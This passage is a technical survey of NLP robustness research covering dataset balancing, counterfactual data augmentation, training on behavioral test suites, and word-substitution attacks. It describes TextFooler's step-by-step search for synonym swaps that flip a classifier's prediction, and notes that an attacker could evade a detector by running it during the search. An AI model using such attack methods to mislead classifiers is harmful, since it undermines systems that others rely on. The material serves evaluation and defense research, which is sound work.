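If every correlation with a single word is spurious, balancing a dataset word by word would remove them all, but Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that a model could still use shortcuts. In their example, the training set has four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. The set is balanced because each word occurs once with each label. A model could still memorize the four pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would remove that cue, but balancing longer and longer combinations would eventually leave nothing to learn. *Competency Problems* requires only that single features be balanced, so the objection counts more against balancing as a remedy than against the paper's definition.

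Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that models need default assumptions. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume that the recipient is happy. Likewise, "amazing" should count as praise unless the context suggests otherwise. But a model may apply the default too confidently. A RoBERTa sentiment model gave a 99.99% probability of "positive" to a sentence that said only that, to the writer's great surprise, the film was different from what they had expected. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models decline to answer in such cases. They do not, however, want models to use social stereotypes as defaults.

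Serrano and colleagues tested balancing on real data. Two of the three had worked on *Competency Problems*, but here they applied its claim only to NLI and duplicate questions, where they consider it "relatively uncontroversial". They weighted the SNLI training examples to spread 3,866 words as evenly as possible over the labels. The average imbalance for single words fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but for a random sample of two-word sequences it rose from 0.059 to 0.122. Models trained on the weighted data still did better when a word's usual label was correct, though the evidence was somewhat weaker than before. A small network without pretraining showed the same bias, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation.

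More selective balancing has had some success. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 to write new NLI pairs and the z-test to discard those that strengthened a correlation. They chose in advance which features to check, including single words, pairs of words, hypothesis length and word overlap. With the filtered data, BERT's accuracy on the hard part of SNLI rose from 80.3% to 82.8%, while its accuracy on the full test set fell from 90.5% to 88.1%. This pattern is consistent with the model relying less on a shortcut, although the new training set was also much larger than the original.

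Researchers still use the same filter on text from newer models. In *FinNLI* (2025), a finance dataset, the word "influenced" had a z of 60 for the neutral label in hypotheses written by Llama. After filtering, "no" still had a z of about 31 for contradiction.

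## Whether training on edited examples removes the reliance

Weighting and filtering mostly work with the texts already in a dataset, whereas counterfactually augmented data adds edited copies. When Kaushik and colleagues trained their SVM on the original and edited versions of every film review, it no longer used "horror" as a sign of a negative review. This result does not show whether models trained this way do better on text from other sources, where the cues found in film reviews may not hold.

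### Sentiment models on unfamiliar reviews

To test this, Kaushik and colleagues trained five sentiment models on the 1,707 original reviews and their revisions, and again on about 3,400 ordinary reviews. They then tested the models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. The table gives accuracy in percent, first with ordinary and then with augmented training data:

| Model | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
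|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The augmented data gave better results in 14 of the 15 comparisons. But on the original test set of film reviews, BERT was slightly less accurate with augmented data (88.5%) than with ordinary data (90.2%).

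Some of the largest gains may be partly due to the test sets, which did not contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. In their follow-up, Kaushik and colleagues balanced the test sets and trained the models again. Naive Bayes then gained only 4 points instead of 16 on Amazon reviews, rising from 74.3% to 78.6%. BERT still gained 3 points on Amazon, 2 on Yelp and 10 on Twitter.

### Why a model uses genre at all

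The follow-up also offers an explanation for the gains, based on a small causal model. Let x₁ be the opinion a review expresses, x₂ its genre, and y the label. A hidden factor z influences both opinion and genre, but only the opinion affects the label:

x₁ = bz + u₁,  x₂ = cz + u₂,  y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent random noise. A linear regression that predicts y from x₁ and x₂ gives the opinion a weight of *a* and the genre a weight of 0. A spurious cue therefore has no influence as long as the model can measure the opinion exactly.

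A text classifier cannot do that, because it misses irony and unusual phrasing. Suppose it observes x₁ with a random error of variance v. If a, b and c are all 1 and so are the variances of z and the u terms, the weights become:

weight on opinion = 3 ÷ (3 + 2v)

weight on genre = v ÷ (3 + 2v)

When v = 1, the weight on the opinion is 0.6 and the weight on the genre is 0.2. As v grows, the weight on the opinion approaches 0 and the weight on the genre approaches 0.5. The model uses the genre to compensate for the part of the opinion it fails to capture.

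If the words that editors changed correspond to x₁ and the others mostly to x₂, then scrambling the edited words in the training data should push a model towards spurious cues and lower its performance most on text from other sources. Scrambling the unedited words should do less harm on such text, and might even help.

Kaushik and colleagues tested the prediction by replacing words in the original training reviews with random ones. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, when they replaced all the words of one kind:

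| Model | Words replaced | Change on IMDb | Change on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | edited | −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | unedited | −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The SVM's results fit the prediction well. Most words in a review are unedited, yet replacing them all with noise slightly improved the SVM on Yelp. BERT lost accuracy on Yelp whether the noise was in the edited or the unedited words, but it lost much less when the noise was in the unedited words.

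For NLI, the researchers used SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the words that justify the label. Scrambling the highlighted words reduced BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.6% to 53.3%, close to chance with the experiment's two labels, while scrambling the other words reduced it only to 70.8%. This comparison is less fair because the researchers chose pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of those had few other words to scramble.

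The pattern did not appear when automatic methods, rather than people, picked out the important words. This suggests that human editors find words whose meaning carries over from one source to another. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training on the edits, since none of the models in the noise experiment was trained on an edited review.

### The same number of ordinary examples

The results for NLI are less favorable. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about 8,300 pairs, either ordinary SNLI pairs or a mix of 1,700 originals and their revisions. Training on the mix raised accuracy on revised premises from 44.6% to 64.6% and on revised hypotheses from 66.1% to 69.6%, but lowered it on ordinary SNLI pairs from 77.8% to 73.5%.

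The artifacts in the hypotheses became weaker, as intended. A hypothesis-only model trained on the mix got 44.0% of ordinary SNLI pairs right, compared with 60.2% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. But the 20-point gain was measured on revised premises, which the same pool of workers had written under the same instructions.

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the augmented pairs improves performance on pairs from other datasets. They trained RoBERTa on the same 8,300 augmented pairs, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. They ran training 20 times on each set, with randomly chosen settings.

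On MultiNLI, models trained on the augmented data did better than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. On the stress test that adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, they did worse than both, even though the set of originals was much smaller. Huang and colleagues suspect that the editors had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

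One likely reason that training on edited examples brought no gain is that an edited copy repeats most of its original. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. A model trained on edits is therefore exposed to less varied language for the same number of examples.

### Whether edits are cheap enough

If editing an example costs less than writing a new one, training sets should be compared at equal cost rather than equal size. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) made this comparison in *More Bang for Your Buck*. Crowd workers edited yes-or-no questions from BoolQ to flip the answer, adding or removing at most four words. This produced 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups, with each group derived from one original question.

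Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit r units. A budget of b then buys C groups of c questions each, where:

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

A budget of 1,500 covers 375 groups of four, or 1,500 questions, when an edit costs as much as a new question (r = 1). The same budget covers about 2,140 questions at r = 0.6 and 3,000 at r = 1/3.

When r, the cost of an edited question relative to a new one, was 0.6 or lower, RoBERTa did better when trained on edited groups than on new questions, both on the expert contrast sets for BoolQ and on yes-or-no questions from MultiRC, another reading dataset. When r was 1, there was no clear gain. The benefit of edits therefore depends on their relative cost. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 for an edited question and guessed that a new one would cost about $0.60, but they did not know what BoolQ's questions had cost. Huang and colleagues, citing an earlier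 study, assume that editing an example takes about as long as writing one, which would remove the cost advantage.

Results for the full training sets, which cost different amounts, give a sense of what the edits add. Accuracy is in percent:

| Training questions | MultiRC | BoolQ | Crowd edits of BoolQ | Expert contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (9,427) | 70.3 | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 |
| Edited groups (9,727) | 76.5 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 |
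| Both | 78.8 | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 |

The first two training sets are almost the same size. Training on the edited groups gave a 10-point advantage on other crowd edits, but the model was slightly less accurate on expert edits. So a model can learn how one group of editors works without becoming more reliable on another group's edits. The gain on MultiRC is harder to explain as learning the editors' habits, since its questions are unedited and come from a different source.

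### When editors change only some of what matters

Nitish Joshi and He He propose a reason for these mixed results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Suppose the premise describes two children eating pizza and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis changes the label from entailment to contradiction. In this pair, only the verb predicts the label. The number "two" appears with both labels, so a model that counts words will learn to ignore it, just as it learns to ignore "horror". It will then miss the contradiction when someone changes "two" to "three".

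Joshi and He make the argument precise with a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and all features are numbers that depend on it:

robust features: x_r ~ N(y·μ_r, I)

spurious features: x_s ~ N(y·μ_s, I)

N(m, I) is a normal distribution with mean m and independent components of variance 1. Only the robust features keep their relation to the label in the test data. The vectors μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, so the robust and spurious features are equally informative during training.

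A linear model fitted by least squares to unedited data weights the robust and spurious features in the same way, at μ_r/3 and μ_s/3, whereas the ideal model would use weights of μ_r/2 and 0. If an editor moves all the robust features to where the opposite label would put them and leaves the spurious ones unchanged, least squares on the resulting data recovers exactly the ideal model.

Now suppose that the editor moves only some of the robust features, and let t be their share of the squared length of μ_r. The fitted model ignores the spurious features, as it should, but it also ignores the robust features the editor left alone. Its error, defined as the average squared difference between its output and the ideal model's on test data, is:

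error with incomplete edits = (1 − t) ÷ (2(1 + t))

The error without any edits is 1/6, or about 0.167.

| Share of the robust signal edited (t) | Error with edits | Compared with no edits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | better |
| 0.75 | 0.071 | better |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | the same |
| 0.25 | 0.300 | worse |

Augmentation therefore does harm if the edits cover less than half of the robust signal. The paper reports a threshold of about 0.77, but its derivation omits the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, and including it gives 0.5. The exact threshold has little meaning for real text, where nobody can measure how much of the robust signal the edits cover. But with real text too, an incomplete set of edits discards good evidence along with bad, and augmentation can help or hurt overall.

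### Training on one kind of edit

To see whether this happens with real edits, Joshi and He sorted the crowd edits of SNLI by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on every type. The baseline was 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over five samples of the training data:

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
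|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.1 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 66.8 | 63.6 |
| Word replaced | 81.8 | 74.0 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 68.8 | 67.0 |
| Words inserted | 71.1 | 79.0 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 68.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.2 | 76.6 | 75.4 | 70.8 | 67.3 | 70.4 |

The results of training on insertions fit the theory. Accuracy improved on insertions and deletions but fell on the other four types of edit, by 9 points for negation. An insertion adds a detail, such as "tall" in "The tall man is digging the ground", and a model trained on many insertions may rely mainly on extra words.

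The other two kinds of training did no harm. In the paper's main comparison, which used a single sample of pairs, training on replaced words also lowered accuracy on all five other types, by 3 to 6 points. That loss disappeared when Joshi and He repeated the experiment with more samples. On BoolQ, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every other type of edit, while training on negation edits slightly lowered accuracy on replaced words and phrases. Models may therefore learn to neglect unedited features, but the risk depends on the kind of edit.

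With the training set fixed at 1,400 pairs, accuracy on MultiNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. With the existing mix of edits, augmented data beat ordinary SNLI data on MultiNLI only below about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, its results leveled off and the ordinary data overtook it. The workers seem to have kept making the same kinds of edit.

The effect also depended on the model. BERT scored 60.2% on MultiNLI with augmented data and 59.7% with ordinary data, a negligible difference. RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining, scored 70.0% with augmented data and 73.8% with ordinary data. A stronger model may already use the features that the edits change, so it would have less to gain from the edits and could still stop using other features.

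The edits also strengthened two known artifacts. Compared with the original data, the augmented data had an even larger share of contradictions among hypotheses that contain a negation word, and an even larger share of entailments among pairs with high word overlap. Accuracy on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions fell from 63.3% with ordinary data to 55.7% with augmented data, which supports Huang and colleagues' suspicion about their own negation result.

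### Edits written by machines

If crowd workers make too few kinds of edit, software might supply more, but early attempts did badly. Kaushik and colleagues used four style-transfer systems, which rewrite a text to change an attribute such as its sentiment, to produce a version of each review with the opposite sentiment. When these rewrites were added to its training data, BERT scored between 61.8% and 78.4% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% with ordinary reviews and 83.3% with crowd edits.

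*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) drops the requirement that edits be minimal. The method extracts a sentence's topics, such as "movie" and "plot devices", by linking its phrases to a database of concepts. A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on sentences of the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence with that sentiment, and the decoding procedure pushes it to include the extracted phrases. One variant also keeps the longest neutral opening of the original sentence.

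One reviewer had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game and ended the review, "I can't wait to buy it for PS2." The new version of the review keeps the complaint about renting but ends by not recommending the game. An older method, which replaces words with their antonyms, changed only "Unfortunately" to "Fortunately", so the review was still positive but had a negative label.

Howard and colleagues trained RoBERTa on sentences from film reviews and, to keep the comparison fair, used 2,203 counterfactuals from each source and equal amounts of training data. These are accuracies in percent, averaged over 30 runs, with the variant that keeps the opening:

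| Source of counterfactuals | Expert contrast sets | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Antonym swaps | 89.4 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals | 90.0 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Crowd workers | 92.8 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser rewrites did better than antonym swaps on all four tests and matched the crowd edits on Amazon and Yelp. But outside film reviews, the gains over training without counterfactuals are small, at most 1.5 points for the machine rewrites and 2.4 for the crowd edits. The comparison also slightly favors the rewrites, because the GPT-2 models were trained on SST-2, a second labeled dataset that the baseline was not trained on.

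Howard and colleagues compared training on rewrites that stayed close to the original with training on rewrites that strayed further. The closer rewrites gave slightly better results on the contrast sets and on the Twitter and Amazon data. Rewrites produced without the required phrases gave worse results.

A bigger problem is that many of the labels are wrong. Howard and colleagues checked 50 rewrites from each automatic method and found that only about half of those from the variant in the table had changed the sentiment. The older methods did worse. The researchers concluded that such rewrites are unsuitable as test data. It is also unclear why training on the rewrites helped, since a dataset with so many wrong labels should not teach a model much about which words determine sentiment. The rewrites may help partly by adding varied sentences.

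Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *AutoCAD*, tried to control the labels automatically, with a method that works for both sentiment and NLI:

1. A classifier trained on the original data identifies the words that most affect its prediction. The score of a word is the size of the gradient, meaning how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the numbers that represent the word.
2. The software blanks out the highest-scoring words.
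3. T5, a language model trained to fill in blanks, writes replacements to fit a different label. Its training penalizes it for restoring the original words when the requested label is wrong for them.
4. The classifier labels the result, and the software discards it if the classifier disagrees with the requested label.

Wen and colleagues report that the added examples improved accuracy on data from other sources for both tasks, with results comparable to or better than those from crowd edits.

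The first and last steps both depend on a classifier that has learned the dataset's artifacts. The words it picked overlapped only moderately with those people had highlighted (F1 of 0.46). The last step may also remove some of the most useful examples. If the classifier associates "not" with contradiction, it will tend to reject an edited pair in which a hypothesis with "not" is entailed, even though such pairs could correct the shortcut.

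### Fine-tuning on a behavioral test suite

Developers can also train on the tests themselves. This nearly eliminated failures by Microsoft's offensive-content detector on new sentences from the same templates. To find out whether a model also improves on behaviors nobody thought to test, developers need to leave whole tests out of the training data.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained BERT on tweets, fine-tuned it on part of the HateCheck hate speech suite, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy improved on behaviors absent from the fine-tuning data, and improved even more on absent identity groups. The larger improvement on identity groups is unsurprising because HateCheck uses the same templates for every group. When they held back a whole class of behaviors, such as everything involving negation, accuracy did not improve. Performance on ordinary tweets got worse.

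A year later, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, extended the experiment to CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. They first trained BERT on each task's ordinary data, then fine-tuned it on a mixture of ordinary data and tests. They report a combined score G, the harmonic mean of the suite's average pass rate s and the held-out score h:

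G = 2sh ÷ (s + h)

Solving for s gives these pass rates:

| Task | No training on tests | Same behaviors, new cases | Behavior held back | Capability held back | Test type held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61% | 97% | 89% | 72% | 60% |
| Duplicate questions | 63% | 97% | 70% | 65% | 64% |
| Reading comprehension | 56% | 97% | 58% | 51% | 51% |

For sentiment, a good part of the gain from fine-tuning carried over to behaviors and capabilities outside the training data. For duplicate questions, the gain on a new capability was about 2 points, and for reading comprehension the pass rate fell. A developer who looked only at the second column of figures would miss these differences and conclude that fine-tuning had nearly solved all three tasks. The held-out scores changed by less than 2 points in each task.

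Those held-out scores depended on keeping ordinary data in the training mixture. When Luz de Araujo and Roth fine-tuned on tests alone, accuracy on SST-2 fell from 91.7% to 82.3%. On SQuAD, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 84.6% to 3.8%, although the model answered the suite's simple labeled questions almost perfectly. On ordinary passages, some models trained this way returned the first word, a full stop or nothing.

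Invariance tests encourage this behavior. To train on them, Luz de Araujo and Roth used a loss that compares the probabilities p for the original text with the probabilities q for the edited one:

loss = −Σ pₖ log qₖ

The sum runs over the possible answers k. A model that gives the same answer to everything with complete confidence has a loss of zero, the lowest possible. A sentiment model fine-tuned only on invariance and directional tests came close to this, but with opposite answers for two kinds of text. It labeled 95% of SST-2's film-review sentences negative, when 47% were. It labeled fewer than 1% of the suite's template sentences, which covered airlines and other subjects, negative, when 43% were.

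Fine-tuning on templates can also teach a model a rule that is right for one test and wrong for its counterpart. CheckList's tests of swapped names use nearly identical templates for two-way relations such as "dating" and one-way relations such as "lying to", but the correct labels are opposite. A model fine-tuned on one of these templates may learn that examples with swapped names always get the same label, and then fail the other test completely. Models trained on neither template did better because they had no such rule to apply.

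## How these tests differ from adversarial attacks

Invariance tests and adversarial attacks can apply identical edits, but an invariance test estimates how often an arbitrary edit changes a prediction, while an attack tests whether it can find any edit that does.

### How TextFooler searches for an edit

TextFooler is the attack with which Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. It needs no access to the model's parameters, only its predictions and their probabilities. Starting from a text that the model classifies correctly, it works as follows:

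1. It deletes each word in turn and records how much the prediction depends on that word.
2. It skips function words such as "the" and takes the most important word that remains. It then looks up as many as 50 close synonyms, using word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) built to place synonyms near each other.
3. It discards synonyms with a different part of speech, and those that change the sentence too much according to a separate model that scores sentence similarity.
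4. It tries the remaining synonyms. If any of them changes the prediction, it keeps the one with the highest similarity score and stops.
5. If none does, it keeps the synonym that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and moves on to the next word.

The importance score in step 1 is the fall in the probability p of the correct label:

importance of w = p(text) − p(text without w)

TextFooler scores each word by how much deleting it lowers the probability of the predicted label. If the deletion changes the prediction, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability. Suppose a model predicts that "The plot is dull and the acting is wooden" is negative, with a probability of 0.90. Deleting "wooden" lowers this to 0.65, so "wooden" scores 0.25. Deleting "dull" lowers it to 0.40, which changes the prediction to positive and raises that label's probability from 0.10 to 0.60.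 "Dull" therefore scores 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, and TextFooler replaces it first.

One review said that the characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations", were totally estranged from reality. TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which changed a small neural network's answer. The attack queried BERT an average of 166 times for a review of about 20 words, and 1,134 times for the longer IMDb reviews.

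Much of the attack's power comes from using the model to decide which words to change. Jin and colleagues also ran a version that picked the words at random, changed the same share of them and was otherwise identical. The success rates below follow from the accuracies they report for BERT:

| Dataset | Accuracy before | After, random words | After, ranked words | Success, random words | Success, ranked words |
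|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% | 21% | 87% |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% | 14% | 87% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% | 34% | 96% |

Even the random version searches harder than an invariance test, because it tries many synonyms for each word and keeps the most damaging one.

Adversarial examples are partly specific to the model under attack. Jin and colleagues used TextFooler to alter IMDb reviews until a small recurrent network misclassified them, and BERT still classified 87.9% of the altered reviews correctly. Errors carried over more often on SNLI, where BERT's accuracy was 59.3% on pairs altered to fool ESIM, an older NLI model.

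### Why an attack's score is higher

On Quora's duplicate questions, *Beyond Accuracy* reports that BERT failed 13.1% of the CheckList cases that replaced words in real question pairs with synonyms. Chen and colleagues ran a synonym attack on a BERT model trained on the same dataset and succeeded on 21.2% of the examples it had classified correctly. The synonym lists and denominators differ, so the two rates are only roughly comparable.

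With a larger search the gap can be enormous. If each attempt fools the model with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the share of examples on which at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 64, this is about 73%. Real attempts are not independent, because some examples are much easier to turn into failures than others, but the guided search in *JevOut* similarly raised Jev's failure rate from about 2% to 61% with up to 64 attempts.

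An attack success rate means little unless we know how many attempts and which edits were allowed. When Jin and colleagues removed the sentence-similarity check from TextFooler, BERT's accuracy under attack on film reviews fell from 11.5% to 6.2%. But the attack could then change "very expressive" to "very diction", which is not a fair test of the model.

### Attacks, invariance tests and contrast sets compared

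Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite of contrast sets". Invariance tests share features with both:

| | Word-substitution attack | Invariance test | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the edit | A search algorithm, for each example | A tester, who sets one rule for all examples | An expert, for each example |
| Correct label after the edit | Meant to stay the same | Meant to stay the same | Usually changes |
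| Model consulted while choosing | Yes, often hundreds of times | No | No |
| Error found | Oversensitivity | Oversensitivity | Mostly undersensitivity |
| Meaning of the score | Share of correctly classified examples on which the search found an error | Share of examples on which an arbitrary edit of one kind changed the prediction | Share of sets in which every answer is right |

A classifier that always answers "positive" gets the best possible result under a synonym attack and the worst possible result on a contrast set, because the attack's edits are meant to preserve the correct label and the contrast set's edits change it. Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, each paired with an edited copy that has the opposite label. The attack starts from the 50 positive originals, which the classifier gets right. No synonym will change its answer, so the attack success rate is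 0 ÷ 50 = 0%. On the contrast set, the classifier gets exactly one review right in each pair, so its contrast consistency, the share of pairs in which it gets both reviews right, is 0 ÷ 100 = 0%.

A classifier with the opposite failure is just as easy to construct. If it has memorized the 100 original reviews and gives the opposite label to any altered copy, its contrast consistency is 100%, because every edit in the contrast sets changes the label. Its attack success rate is also 100%, as long as each review has at least one word with a usable synonym. Neither score can therefore be used in place of the other.

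The antonym attack by Chen and colleagues instead tests for undersensitivity by replacing a single word. It would succeed against the classifier that always answers "positive" on every positive review that an antonym can make negative. Such an attack works only where software can change the correct label fairly reliably, so Chen and colleagues left out neutral NLI pairs and non-duplicate question pairs.

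### The same models on several kinds of test

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, asked whether larger and newer models still had the weaknesses found in BERT. They fine-tuned 19 models from five families, with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested them with CheckList, adversarial attacks and existing challenge sets. For the contrast sets, they used a separate model that needed no further training.

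Some older problems had largely disappeared. The best NLI model scored 98.9% on the part of HANS where a hypothesis reuses the words of the premise. But on the parts about subsequences and constituents, no model with at least 85% accuracy on its own test set scored above 71.2%. Better training data seems to help. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on WANLI, a newer NLI dataset, scored 97.8% on subsequences and 79.1% on constituents, although it was only 78.3% accurate on WANLI.

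All 19 models had a held-out accuracy above 89% on Quora's duplicate questions. Their accuracy on CheckList's 53 tests was much lower and varied widely, down to 51% for the smallest model in Meta's OPT family of language models. The table shows the strongest model of each family. The last column gives the share of tests on which the family's accuracy dropped at least once by 10 points or more from one model size to the next.

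| Model | Tests with at least 95% accuracy | Tests below 60% | Tests with a large drop at some size |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa large (0.4 billion parameters) | 45.3% | 28.3% | 1.9% |
| DeBERTa large (0.4 billion) | 45.3% | 22.6% | 1.9% |
| OPT (6.7 billion) | 34.0% | 32.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion) | 26.4% | 35.8% | 18.9% |
| T5 (11 billion) | 45.3% | 15.1% | 22.6% |

Larger models did better within most families, up to a point, but the type of model mattered at least as much. RoBERTa did better than an OPT model almost 20 times its size. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks because OPT comes in six sizes and RoBERTa in two, so OPT has more chances to show a drop.

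On seven of the tests, no model got more than 60% right. One of the seven pairs "Is Elizabeth beating Adam?" with "Is Adam beating Elizabeth?", much like the test of swapped names that RoBERTa failed completely in 2020. Another pairs a question about whether someone is an educator or an accountant with one about whether the person is both. At least one of the seven may have a faulty label. The published list of tests labels "How can I become less hopeful?" and "How can I become more hopeless?" as not duplicates, though most readers would say they are. If the scoring used that label, models that called the questions duplicates were marked wrong for a correct answer.

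Gupta and colleagues tested Flan-T5-11B, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on CondaQA and all the original contrast sets except those for parsing and photographs. They gave the model a description of each task and eight worked examples. Its accuracy on the original examples was much higher than its contrast consistency. Some gap is inevitable, because a model can only be consistent on a set if it gets the original right, but consistency was low in absolute terms on every dataset except IMDb.

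Consistency had risen a lot since the models of 2020 on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, Flan-T5's higher accuracy did not bring a matching rise in consistency. Flan-T5 had seen the training data for every task tested except CondaQA, so inexperience with the tasks is not the reason. Asking it to write out its reasoning first did not raise consistency on any dataset. Sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer helped only on MC-TACO and MATRES, the two datasets about time.

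### A stricter count of successful attacks

Gupta and colleagues then turned to the attacks themselves. They ran TextFooler and four other attacks on the 19 models, using 100 examples each from MultiNLI and AG News. The usual formula counts an attack as successful whenever the prediction becomes wrong relative to the original label. They added two conditions: the original label must still be correct after the edit, and a detector must not have recognized the text as an attack. In the notation used earlier, with A(x) for the altered text and O for the label a careful human would give:

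strict success rate = (number of examples with f(x) = y, f(A(x)) ≠ y, O(A(x)) = y and A(x) undetected) ÷ (number of examples with f(x) = y)

On MultiNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT-2 XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. The 6% is based on only 100 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%, but chance cannot explain a fall this large.

The two conditions correct for different things. If an attack changes the correct label, it hasn't exposed an error, because the model's new answer may be right. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise "a kid with red hat is running" entails "a kid is running", but TextFooler replaces "kid" with "girl", and "a girl is running" doesn't follow from the premise. A model that switches its answer to "neutral" is therefore correct. A detector doesn't change the model, so GPT-2 XL remains just as oversensitive with a detector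 in front of it.

TextFooler and two of the other attacks changed the correct label in 40% of the MultiNLI examples on average. If GPT-2 XL was typical, between 55% and 60% of the attacks on it fooled the model without changing the correct label. That would be the right figure for studying oversensitivity. The detector would account for the rest of the fall in the success rate, down to 6%, and would have to have caught about nine in ten of the valid attacks.

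However, Gupta and colleagues had trained the detector, a BERT classifier, to tell ordinary examples from ones altered by TextFooler, the same attack that produced the 6%. The detector still recognized between 40% and 84% of the valid MultiNLI examples from three attacks it was not trained on, but did worse against BAE, which uses a masked language model to pick replacements that fit the context. It also wrongly flagged 6.6% of ordinary MultiNLI examples and 0.8% of ordinary AG News ones. None of the attacks tried to evade the detector. The 6% is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker, who could run the detector during the search and reject any edit it recognized.

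The figure for changed labels is uncertain too, because GPT-4 supplied the labels. One of the researchers checked a sample by hand, and the team put GPT-4's error rate at 10% to 20%. Such errors tend to inflate the count of changed labels. If GPT-4 mislabels 20% of the examples whose label has not changed, and each mistake counts as a changed label, then a true share of c is measured as c + 0.2(1 − c). A measured share of 40% would then correspond to a true share of 25%.

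Human judgments support a lower figure, though not a reassuring one. Jin and colleagues found that people's labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of SNLI pairs. Gupta and colleagues checked TextFooler's MultiNLI examples by hand and found that 35% had no clear label, because the new words had made them incomprehensible or left two labels equally plausible. A fair test should leave these examples out, since counting them as either changed or unchanged is arbitrary.

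The problem is smaller for news topics, where labels changed in 11% to 32% of cases depending on the attack. An article about a football match is still a sports article after most word substitutions, but changing any word in two short sentences can change the relation between them. Attacks that misspell words change meaning less than attacks that replace them. For DeepWordBug, which edits characters, only 17% of the MultiNLI examples had no clear label. Even so, the stricter count lowered its success rate by 51.5 percentage points on MultiNLI and 20.3 on AG News.

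### Fixing one error can worsen the other

If developers see only attack success rates, they may train a model to respond less to every kind of edit, including edits that should change its answer. SAFER, the synonym-swapping defense that Chen and colleagues tested on BERT, had this drawback, and their full results show when it appears. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with synonym attacks measuring oversensitivity and antonym attacks undersensitivity:

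| Training | BERT, MultiNLI: synonym / antonym | RoBERTa, MultiNLI: synonym / antonym | BERT, Quora: synonym / antonym | RoBERTa, Quora: synonym / antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6 / 57.5 | 30.9 / 55.9 | 21.2 / 44.9 | 18.9 / 40.5 |
| A2T (trains on successful attacks) | 21.7 / 56.5 | 19.8 / 56.8 | 14.7 / 36.3 | 13.0 / 42.4 |
| SAFER | 10.6 / 63.3 | 10.0 / 67.2 | 4.8 / 50.1 | 4.9 / 46.1 |
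| Balanced Adversarial Training | 25.7 / 34.3 | 27.5 / 33.0 | 15.7 / 16.2 | 16.9 / 13.0 |

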